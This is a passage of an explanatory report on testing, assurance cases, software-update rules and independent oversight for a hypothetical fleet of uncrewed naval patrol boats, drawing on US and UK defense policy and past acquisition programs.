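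An official then has to accept the remaining risk. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and expressly not to the lowest possible level, so the official has to decide what is acceptable. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends writing down the risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behavior before deployment. For the boats, the signed acceptance should state the risk in terms a sailor would understand: up to one breach every five days from two boats, for 12 months, with kayaks and other small craft the hardest to detect. If the manager holds delegated decision authority, the commander of the unit that will run the boats should sign too.

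### An assurance case for the boats

Reviewers could approve every item in that table without knowing whether the items together show that the boats are safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides it into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. Test results come from one boat in particular conditions, so the argument has to justify applying them to the fleet on patrol. If nobody examines that justification, the case only appears to show that the fleet is safe.

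The top claim should be narrow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim name the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. Analysts then break that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. The Department of Defense's guidebook also tells them to look for "defeaters", facts that would make a claim fail.

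Suppose the contractor wants all 20 boats at sea and submits a short case for 99.9 percent reliability inside the approved envelope:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The planner gets into trouble in at most 1 encounter in 100 | Results from a fair sample will hold on patrol | One failure in 388 calm-water encounters | Patrol traffic resembles trial traffic |
| 2. The stop monitor catches at least 9 in 10 planner failures | The braking rule has a proof, and the monitor followed it in trials | 29 clean stops after staged planner failures | The monitor knows where the other vessel is |
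| 3. A breach happens in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | Planner and monitor must both fail: 1/100 × 1/10 | Claims 1 and 2 | A planner failure does not make a monitor failure more likely |
| 4. The boats stay inside the envelope | They measure waves and turn for home at 0.4 meters | Trials of the wave sensor and of remote steering | The boats get home before waves pass 0.5 meters |
| 5. The officer handles what the boat cannot | Alerts arrive in time for a person to act | Officers answered 38 of 40 alerts within 30 seconds | Fleet crews resemble trial crews |

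Claim 3 is the weakest. The stop monitor was running during the 388 encounters, so the result from those encounters already includes its effect, and multiplying by its success rate counts that effect twice. The contractor could fix this by using the logs to count every encounter in which the monitor intervened as a planner failure.

The other fault is harder to repair. The calm-water breach is a defeater for claim 3, because neither the planner nor the monitor detected the launch behind the barge. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. A separate radar for the monitor could not have detected the launch through a steel barge either. The remedy is the rule that the boats stay 310 meters away from anything that hides traffic, but the contractor has not yet tested whether they follow it. Until the contractor resolves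 the problem with claim 3, the evidence supports only 99 percent and two boats.

Claim 4 lacks evidence that waves take at least half an hour to grow from 0.4 to 0.5 meters. A boat 18 kilometers out needs that long to get home at full speed. Checking weather buoy records might settle this in an afternoon.

Building the case takes work, and the guidebook acknowledges that large cases become hard to manage and that analysts struggle to quantify overall confidence. A one-page case like this one will not satisfy a safety engineer, but the decision authority can use it to see which assumption to question.

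### Certifying tasks and comparing with people

Navies qualify junior officers for one duty at a time, and task-based certification does the same for machines. Testers judge whether the system can do a particular job in realistic conditions, approve it for limited operations and add tasks as it matures. They don't certify it for a task if there is not enough evidence that it can do it. The boats could start with transit and patrol. Shadowing a suspicious trawler would come later because it requires deliberately staying near another vessel.

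Comparing the detector's training with a human officer's can mislead, because the detector's skills may not carry over to new conditions as an officer's can. An officer who steers safely past ferries can probably manage a car carrier, and will slow down in unexpected fog without a certificate for fog. The detector's certificate should therefore cover only conditions like those in its tests.

Certifying each task separately can also miss failures that occur when a boat switches between tasks. Suppose a boat on patrol is turning away from a ferry when the waves reach 0.4 meters. It switches to transit, plans a new route home and turns back across the ferry's bow. The boat had passed its tests for both tasks, but no test included the switch.

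Another possible standard is that the machine does at least as well as the people it replaces. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends using established proficiency standards as a baseline, though it notes that a suitable standard may not exist. Suppose the navy's crewed patrol boats breach the 100-meter limit in 1 encounter in 200. The uncrewed boats' record of one failure in 388 encounters is too short to prove that they do better, even though the failure rate is lower. To show at 90 percent confidence that they are no worse than the crews, the uncrewed boats would need 460 encounters without a failure, or 777 with one failure.

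An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose crewed boats have five breaches in 1,000 encounters, spread evenly across all types of vessel, and uncrewed boats have only four, all with the 20 kayaks in the sample. The uncrewed boats are safer overall, but a kayaker's risk has risen from 0.5 percent to 20 percent. The manager should therefore compare results by vessel type and lighting as well as in total. Shared software adds another risk, because every boat with the same detector is likely to misread the same unfamiliar hull, whereas one crew may recognize a hull that another misreads.

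### The British rules

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers fielding, monitoring and updates in one document. It applies to every defense project that includes AI, so it would cover even unarmed patrol boats.

The level of approval depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. The ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, ministers decide on critical risks, while the organization running the project can handle minor ones. A US reviewer looks first at whether a weapon selects its own targets. A British reviewer would also ask how likely the boats are to hit a ferry and how bad that would be.

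JSP 936 has several rules that the boats' manager could borrow:

- Testers must show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside its approved operating conditions, as well as inside them.
- When a system passes from developers to users, the senior officer for responsible AI on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.
- If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organization must take it out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it.
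- If uncertainty about the evidence itself leaves too much risk, the organization must not adopt the AI.

The ministry also allows teams to argue that an AI is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces, and this comparison raises the problem with averages. Like the US directive, JSP 936 sets no reliability figure. It requires clear performance targets and a level of confidence in meeting them that matches the consequences of failure.

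It is uncertain how well the rules work in practice. In its cover note, the ministry called the document an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarizes a June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence and how people work with AI. They concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods, guidance and skills.

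Some of that guidance has since appeared. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's commentary, describes a handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre with templates for model cards and for "system cards", which record risks of the system as a whole. A system card for the boats could record the problem in claim 3, which belongs to neither the planner nor the monitor alone.

### When the software changes

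Directive 3000.09 requires further verification and testing when an armed system changes after its initial operational test, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible and look for new "operating states". The operational test director can then require tests of each new or revised state. If the ways the system can switch between states change, the whole system may need another operational test. An autonomous weapon that has changed substantially also needs new senior approvals.

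An operating state is roughly what the system is doing at a given moment. The boats might have four states: patrolling, avoiding a vessel, stopped and in transit. That allows up to 12 switches from one state to another. Adding a fifth state for shadowing a vessel raises the maximum to 20, so one new feature can add up to eight switches to test, in addition to the new behavior.

The manager can sort changes into three classes before the first one arrives:

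| Change | Class | Evidence needed | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers correct a speed shown in the wrong unit on the officer's screen | Regression tests | Earlier automated tests, run again to confirm that everything still works | Manager |
| Engineers retrain the detector on more pictures of white hulls, producing version 2.6 | Partial retest | Recorded encounters, simulation, 230 new encounters without a missed vessel, and trials with the planner | Manager, with the operational test agency's written agreement |
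| The navy sends the boats to a strait full of speedboats | New decision | A traffic survey, a new envelope and trials in the strait | Decision authority |

A smaller test is enough for the display fix only if the fix cannot affect anything else. Engineers can arrange this through code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software separate from the rest. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, isolation costs more at the start and needs a modular design. Even with isolated code, a display change can affect safety by changing what the person watching notices. If engineers move the alerts to another corner of the screen, the testers should repeat the trial with 40 alerts.

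A retrained detector needs sea trials as well as regression tests. Suppose the team runs versions 2.5 and 2.6 on the same 1,000 recorded encounters. Their results differ in 30 cases, and version 2.6 does better in 22 of them and worse in eight. It has improved on average, but in all eight cases it missed low wooden boats that version 2.5 found. Machine-learning engineers call this "catastrophic forgetting", and JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behavior partly to catch it. Many of the sea trials should therefore use low wooden boats.

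The move to the strait changes no software, so a manager who tracks only version numbers would miss it. When speedboats are traveling at 20 meters per second, a patrol boat at full speed must detect them at 430 meters, but its detector has a range of 400 meters, so the patrol boats would have to slow to 9 meters per second. The speedboats may also differ from anything in the training data. For armed boats, the directive requires the service to watch for changes in the environment as well as in the design.

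The contractor should not decide which class a change belongs to, because a lower class means less work and faster payment. The outside reviewer can decide instead, moving doubtful cases up a class. Small changes can add up, so testers should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test, not just with the previous version.

AI tools may have written part of any update. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on a department-wide instruction that took effect on September 8. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Programs must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. For the boats, even a one-line AI-generated change to the stop monitor would need a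 named reviewer.

If the manager buys these updates through the software pathway, the boats' test strategy should cite by name the supplemental guidance from the department's chief digital and AI office. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the pathway's rules to a hypothetical targeting program and found that they explicitly cover AI testing only when combined with that guidance.

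### When to take the boats out of service

Some failures will first appear on patrol. The Department of Defense's guidebook explains that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many severe failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios and "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail. These measures can disrupt operations, and the data they collect need protection. With only two boats, the navy could set aside one day a month for a red team.

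The boats' own logs are not enough for monitoring, because a boat cannot record a breach involving a kayak its detector missed. The plan also needs a separate source, such as shore radar, the position signals that larger ships broadcast, or people watching randomly chosen hours of raw video. The video matters most for small craft, because kayaks send no position signals and radar can miss them.

The decision authority should agree on the triggers for suspension before the first patrol:

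| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Collision, injury or a stop monitor that fails to act | Every boat with that software stops patrolling the same day |
| Unapproved software on a boat | That boat returns, and testers check the other one |
| Five or more failures in a month | Patrols stop until the test agency has examined the logs |
| Traffic or weather outside what the trials covered | The boats leave the affected area |
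| An officer switches off the stop monitor | The boat stops, and the manager finds out why |

A failure means a breach or a human takeover, as in the demonstration. Two boats have about 600 encounters a month. If they still fail as rarely as in the calm-water trials, they will reach five failures in about one month out of 50, so false alarms will be rare. If their reliability has fallen to 99 percent, they will reach five in about seven months out of ten, and at 97 percent they will reach it practically every month.

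Near misses give earlier warning. Since position errors can reach 20 meters, the navy could define a near miss as any encounter in which another vessel appears to come within 120 meters of a moving boat without a recorded breach. Some of these will be real breaches.

After an incident or near miss, the boat should save its logs and video automatically, and the watch officer should file a short report before the watch ends. The report should go to the manager, the operational test agency and the decision authority's office at the same time. If it went only through the program office, a manager with a deadline could hold it back or soften it. Serious events need a call to the decision authority the same day, while a monthly summary is enough for near misses. The contractor needs the data to find the cause but should have no say in what counts as an incident.

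Any watch officer should be able to stop a boat, and the unit's commander should be able to stop them all. After a suspension, only the decision authority should be able to restart patrols, and that decision should be based on the test agency's findings.

### Can testing keep up with frequent updates?

Program staff will object that these rules make frequent updates impossible. The demonstration took 12 weeks, so a contractor who releases a new detector every month would have at least two newer versions waiting before an equally long test of the first was complete. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes the same difficulty with assurance cases, which traditionally assume a fairly stable system and body of evidence. When AI tools speed up development, people may be unable to keep the case current by hand.

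Delaying a software update is also dangerous, because an enemy who discovers that white hulls confuse the detector could exploit the flaw until the new version is fielded. Directive 3000.09 addresses this risk by requiring proof that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

The usual way to gather evidence after each software change is continuous testing, in which automated tests run on every new build, developers and testers work as one team, and each result shapes the next test. Documentation can be automated too. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defense, describes the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework that produces a timestamped assurance record whenever engineers patch the system, so officials can see what changed and why.

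This works well for the display fix and for much of the retest of a detector. But a timestamp on version 2.6 proves only that it passed 1,000 recorded encounters on a certain night, so someone still has to judge whether those recordings resemble this month's traffic. *Accountable partial understanding* adds that AI tools may select or summarize the evidence, so the test agency should check a sample of the summaries against the raw logs.

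The boats on patrol can shorten the wait for sea trials by running version 2.6 in shadow mode beside version 2.5. Two boats that together have 20 encounters a day would supply the 230 encounters in 12 days. The team would still need some trials with version 2.6 feeding the planner, on a prototype with a safety crew aboard, but these could focus on cases where the two versions disagreed. A retest of about a month seems realistic. The manager has to pay for it in the support contract, and according to the guidebook, contracts and current policy do not always support continuous testing.

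Frequent retraining also leaves each version of the detector little time to accumulate evidence, and automation does not solve this. If each version serves for only one month, 600 encounters without a failure would show only that it succeeds at least 99.6 percent of the time, at 90 percent confidence. That is enough for five boats at the navy's chosen level of risk. To justify all 20, one version would have to complete 2,302 encounters without a failure, which would take two boats about 115 days. The contractor might therefore release display and security fixes as often as necessary but retrain the detector only two or three times a year.

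In an emergency, the decision authority could approve a partly tested version for 30 days under tighter operating limits, for example at half speed and away from ferry routes. Each boat should keep the last fully tested version on board so that the crew can switch back within minutes if the new one malfunctions.

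## What past programs show about these reviews

The reviews proposed for the patrol boats would add cost and months of delay to a program meant to be fast, so a manager who wants them will have to argue that they are worth it. Past programs offer fairly good evidence for checking the technology before the five-year clock starts. There is much less evidence on whether independent review prevents failures, partly because nobody has collected the right data.

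### The files of 45 prototyping programs

Meadows and Teeple (2026), two Army officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, made the broadest recent attempt to learn from past programs. In *Best Practice Alignment and Program Outcomes in DoD Middle Tier Acquisition*, they searched the central files of rapid prototyping programs for six recommended practices: modular design with open interfaces, iterative development, modeling and simulation, delegation of decisions, a sound business case, and technology readiness at entry.

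The study started with 84 programs that the Department of Defense's database lists under successful outcomes and 21 under unsuccessful ones. It kept the 39 successful programs and six unsuccessful ones that had at least one major planning document on file, such as an acquisition strategy or a test master plan. These programs had 356 documents in total. A Gemini language model on the department's GenAI.mil service assessed each document once for each practice. It had to quote the relevant passages and give a score from 0, for no mention, to 3, for concrete and workable mechanisms.

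Technology readiness separated the two groups most clearly, with an average of 1.566 for successful programs and 0.997 for unsuccessful ones. Only two types of document had at least ten examples in each group, and readiness shows the widest gap in both:

| Practice | Decision memoranda: successful | Decision memoranda: unsuccessful | Acquisition strategies: successful | Acquisition strategies: unsuccessful |
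|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular design | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| Iterative development | 1.53 | 1.27 | 2.78 | 2.36 |
| Modeling and simulation | 0.36 | 0.38 | 2.17 | 1.80 |
| Delegation | 2.11 | 2.56 | 2.71 | 2.50 |
| Business case | 2.51 | 2.80 | 2.89 | 2.64 |
| Technology readiness | 1.47 | 0.67 | 1.88 | 1.09 |

These scores rate a program's documents and are not technology readiness levels. The readiness score reflects how openly and thoroughly a document discusses maturity, so a program could earn a 3 by explaining in detail that its detector had only reached readiness level 3. Meadows and Teeple acknowledge that documents show what a program intended, not what it did.

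The comparison also depends on very few failures. If one of the six unsuccessful programs had scored two points higher on readiness, the group's average would have risen by a third of a point, which is more than half the gap. The officers call it imprudent to draw statistical inferences from such a small group. They ran regressions only to see which practices tend to appear together, and found, for example, that programs with modular designs also tended to plan for iterative development. Those results do not show whether either practice leads to success.

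The outcome labels are rough too. A program counts as successful if it moved to another pathway, even after a major restructuring of its scope, schedule and funding. It counts as unsuccessful if the prototype went to disposal, although Meadows and Teeple note that disposal can be a valid result. A boat program would therefore count as a failure if it found its detector hopeless after two years and stopped, but as a success if it passed the same detector on to a fielding program.

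The scoring has some weaknesses. The officers reviewed the model's output but do not report how often it agreed with human scorers. One average in their tables is 4.00 on a scale that ends at 3, and the text contradicts itself on which group did better at modeling and simulation.

The study is still useful to the boats' manager because it shows what the files lack. The tables list only five test master plans and 14 assessments of test results for all 45 programs. Others may exist in service files or classified systems, but an analyst using the central database could not tell what evidence most of these programs had when officials made their decisions. The 45 successful programs dropped for thin files were all below the major-system threshold, as the patrol boats may be. Unless someone deliberately keeps a record of the boats' reviews, later managers will probably learn nothing from them.

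### Technology maturity at entry

The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the costliest weapon programs, including 23 on the middle tier whose planned spending totals at least $49 billion. GAO treats a technology as mature at technology readiness level 7. It accepts level 6 for satellite technologies because engineers can seldom test them in space beforehand.

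| Finding on middle-tier programs | Number |
|---|---|
| Entered with immature technology, 2018 to 2025 | 18 of 40 |
| Current programs in that group whose technology is still immature | 7 of 8 |
| Started without identifying any critical technologies, since 2018 | 11 |
| Rapid fielding programs that have fully moved into production | 1 of 4 |
| Current programs that do not plan a minimum viable product, a first usable version to build on | 14 of 23 |

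Some of the 18 programs started at level 3 or 4, with consequences that appeared years later. Two hypersonic weapons programs with immature technologies have postponed their move to the next pathway by at least a year. A third, the Navy's Hypersonic Air-Launched Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare missile, ended its middle-tier effort early without delivering a capability. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines now expects to take 14 years from its middle-tier start to an initial capability. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered rapid fielding with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

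This evidence is better than the Naval Postgraduate School's because it follows technologies over time, but the programs compared still differ in many ways. The F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that has flown since the 1970s, and a hypersonic missile would be a harder project under any rules. The mechanism is still easy to see, because a five-year program cannot spend four years finding out whether its main component works.

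GAO recommended that the Department of Defense either require mature technologies at entry or have programs develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed. This standard would be demanding for the boats because their detector reached only level 6 in calm water, even after trials on a prototype, and GAO would still call it immature. The manager could satisfy the recommendation by maturing the detector on a crewed workboat before starting the five-year period, or by planning a first version that a human steers remotely.

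Technology levels measure the maturity of learned software only roughly, and GAO's annual figures do not separate AI components from engines or seekers. In June 2023, GAO reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI, and recommended that it and the three military departments write some. The manual on testing AI followed in December 2024, but it does not cover which data rights contracting officers should buy.

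### Three uncrewed programs

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Defense Department publicly named its first purchase, the Switchblade 600 attack drone, in May 2024. By the August 2025 deadline, the department had fielded hundreds of systems, according to press reports.

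The department set the date and the quantity before the public knew which systems would meet them or how well those systems worked. The shortfall may have come from slow factories, late funding, or testers rightly holding back drones that were not ready, so it doesn't show that any review failed. The number of drones delivered can't tell us which of these happened, and fielding more drones that did not work would have improved it.

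Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in the Navy's trials of small uncrewed boats. Off California that July, a BlackSea Technologies boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a Saronic boat hit the stalled boat's side and went over the deck. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was not seriously hurt.

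A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought the technology, then paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. By then the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea's boats.

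The accidents alone do not establish that officials approved these trials too soon. Trials are meant to find faults, and two empty boats on a test range are a good place to find them. Judging the approval would require details that have not become public: whether those software versions had run together before, what the range's safety office had allowed, and which hazards the officials had accepted.

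The reported cause supports the advice to test connections between components as well as the components. It also suggests that a crew member should physically disconnect a patrol boat's propulsion before anyone tows the boat, a precaution that a review of the autonomy could easily miss.

The XM30, the Army's new infantry combat vehicle, began as the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, which the Army intended soldiers to be able to operate remotely. The program received its middle-tier designation in 2018 and first committed funds in 2021. According to GAO, the program did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after the designation, and the Army then found several of them immature.

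In this case, the record does point to a weak entry decision. Without a list of critical technologies, nobody could rate their maturity, so the official who approved the start had no basis for judging whether five years would be enough. GAO warns that the immature technologies now raise the risk of delay. It doesn't attribute the problem to autonomy, and the vehicle may still succeed.

### How judgment goes wrong

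A manager has to defend the program's budget and also report honestly on whether the program works. These duties conflict when a trial goes badly, because a bad report may lead to the program losing its funding and the manager's colleagues losing their jobs. Even an honest manager who has explained for three years why the boats will succeed will tend to see a breach as a one-off. If the manager also holds delegated decision authority, they don't have to persuade anyone else. The Naval Postgraduate School's scores do not show whether delegation does harm, since unsuccessful programs scored higher on delegation in their decision memoranda but lower in their acquisition strategies.

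The damage from fixed dates is harder to see. GAO found that two of the large conventional programs it examined had officially delayed their initial operational capability by about a year or more. Eight others had delayed the events leading up to it, such as operational testing or the production decision. When earlier events slip but the final date doesn't move, programs usually shorten testing to make up the time.

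If the patrol boats arrived eight weeks late for their 12-week demonstration and the fielding date did not move, testers working at the planned rate would complete about 129 encounters in each sea condition instead of 388. Even if the boats had no failures, the tests could demonstrate only 98.2 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, short of the required 99 percent. There would be considerable pressure to accept "no failures observed" instead.

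A different problem arises when developers test their own work, because they bring the same assumptions to the test as to the design. If the detector's engineers never thought of a condition, it will be missing from both the training images and the test set. Outside testers have blind spots too, but probably not the same ones.

The last error is changing the standard after seeing the result. In the boats' rough-water trials, relabeling the human takeovers as "normal supervision" would turn a fail into a pass. If the original standard was wrong, as it sometimes is, the users should set a new one and the testers should run new encounters against it.

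### Cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to counter these pressures. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the people who run the programs. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth wrote that the office's "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed the fielding of good systems, and that he estimated savings of $300 million a year. Civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) puts the planned reductions at about 74 percent of staff and almost 80 percent of the budget.

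The list of programs the office oversees also shrank. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the department reported 251 programs on the list on August 5, 2025, and 94 had disappeared from the website two days later. If the other 157 stayed, the office went from two programs per authorized civilian post to about five. These figures leave out military staff and contractors, so they show the direction of the change better than the actual workload.

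GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) concluded that the cuts made in the reorganization had reduced the office's ability to oversee operational and live-fire testing, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that this is a finding of risk. GAO did not identify any fielded weapon with a problem that testers had missed because of the cuts. GAO noted that, as of June, the office was still analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

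According to SimIS's *GAO* (2026), a contractor's digest of the review, officers who assess programs for the test office told GAO that the services could use the middle tier, a rapid acquisition pathway, to sidestep operational and live-fire testing. The digest does not name a program that has done so.

The public can also see less. DOT&E maintained in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. By August it had taken its reports off its public website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The department called the removal a proactive security measure. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site on August 17 without the links to them, and posted its own copies. Adversaries read such reports, so the security argument has some force, but it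 would be stronger if the department had removed the files themselves.

This makes central oversight of the patrol boats less likely and the Navy's own operational test agency more important. The central office may not get involved in such a small program at any point in its five years. The manager should therefore reserve the Navy agency's people early and state in the test strategy that the agency has the right to report directly to the decision authority.

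### The alternative test pathway

Meanwhile, Congress required an alternative test and evaluation pathway for designated acquisition programs in the fiscal 2026 defense act. In *After DOT&E*, Jones (2025) took the Senate's original proposal for the pathway as a sign that lawmakers, too, saw an urgent need for reform.

The fiscal 2027 bills would amend that requirement. The U.S. Senate's version would replace one subsection's reference to "software and covered hardware" with a reference to the software acquisition pathway. This appears to tie the subsection to a program's legal route rather than the kind of product. Section 218 of the House compromise text has the same purpose. Section 212 of that text deals with the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, so legislation may end the dispute over the website.

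If the Senate's wording survives, different parts of the same patrol boat could fall under different test rules. A detector and planner bought through the software pathway might qualify for the alternative route, while the hull, engine and stop monitor stayed under the middle tier's test rules. Each set of parts could then pass its own tests without anyone testing the whole boat. The manager should read the final text before choosing pathways, and should name one test agency responsible for the complete boat regardless of the final wording.

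### Speed or independence

People who want lighter reviews argue first that the military must keep pace with its enemies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that military operations in 2026 exposed a "lagging pace" in acquiring innovative technologies and slow, incomplete use of lessons from modern battlefields. On this view, even a boat that works perfectly is a failure if it arrives three years after sailors needed it. Jones presents the smaller test office as a chance to reduce friction and concentrate on what the law requires. Supporters also argue that crews and enemies find things in a month of operations that no test planner would have thought of.

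They can point out that heavy oversight also has a poor record. Large conventional programs now average over 12 years from start to initial capability, according to GAO. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended canceling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. The Navy cut its new frigate program from 20 ships to two after the design remained unstable for years. If milestone reviews reliably stopped bad programs, these would have ended sooner.

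But the frigate and the control system are poor arguments for less scrutiny. GAO had recommended that the Navy assess whether the frigate's design was complete before construction began on the second ship. In 2019, it also reported that the satellite program was not taking in users' feedback and had a growing list of unaddressed problems. The reviewers had these warnings and the programs continued anyway, which suggests that the authority to stop a program matters more than the number of meetings.

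Those who want stronger independent review point first to the harm that flawed systems can cause. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, quoted by Terrill, wrote that public test reports help ensure that the department fixes critical deficiencies "so service members are not harmed or killed". Senator Jack Reed called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton crew could not oversee critical programs, according to Military Times. Shared software strengthens their case because one fault can affect a whole fleet. Even if a navy recalls a faulty detector the next morning, it may already have caused a collision with a kayak.

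GAO wants both faster, iterative development and testers involved from the start. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy in full and five in part, and rejected one.

Much of the disagreement about the boats concerns fleet size. Suppose a hidden flaw causes a breach in 1 encounter in 100, and the navy needs a week after the first breach to find the cause and stop patrols. With all 20 boats at sea and 200 encounters a day, the first breach comes after about half a day, and 14 more follow during the week. With two boats and 20 encounters a day, the first breach comes after about five days, and the navy should expect one or two more. Starting with two boats therefore delays discovery of the flaw by less than a week and avoids about a dozen breaches. The supporters of speed are right that the navy can learn things from use that it cannot learn from tests, but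 it can learn most of them with two boats.

This works less well in a war, when two boats may be useless because the navy needs 20 that evening. A commander might reasonably accept 15 breaches to protect a harbor. The reviewers' job is then to ensure that the commander knows the number and that it comes from someone who does not profit from it.

Neither side has the evidence to settle the general question. Accident counts are not enough, because a program that tests hard will have more accidents in trials and perhaps fewer afterward. It would be more useful to know how many weeks independent testing added to each program, how many serious faults it found that the developer had missed, and how many faults appeared only after fielding. Meadows and Teeple also call for systematic data on what happens after a program moves on, and for interviews about why officials made their decisions.

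The department has accidentally created a chance to collect such figures. Researchers could follow the 94 programs that left the oversight list in 2025 and compare them with those that stayed. They would have to account for the fact that officials removed the less risky programs and that programs with less testing record fewer faults. Reports from the units that use the weapons would therefore be better evidence than the programs' own files. The patrol boats' manager can contribute with little effort by recording who found each serious fault, when they found it, and whether the boats were already on patrol.
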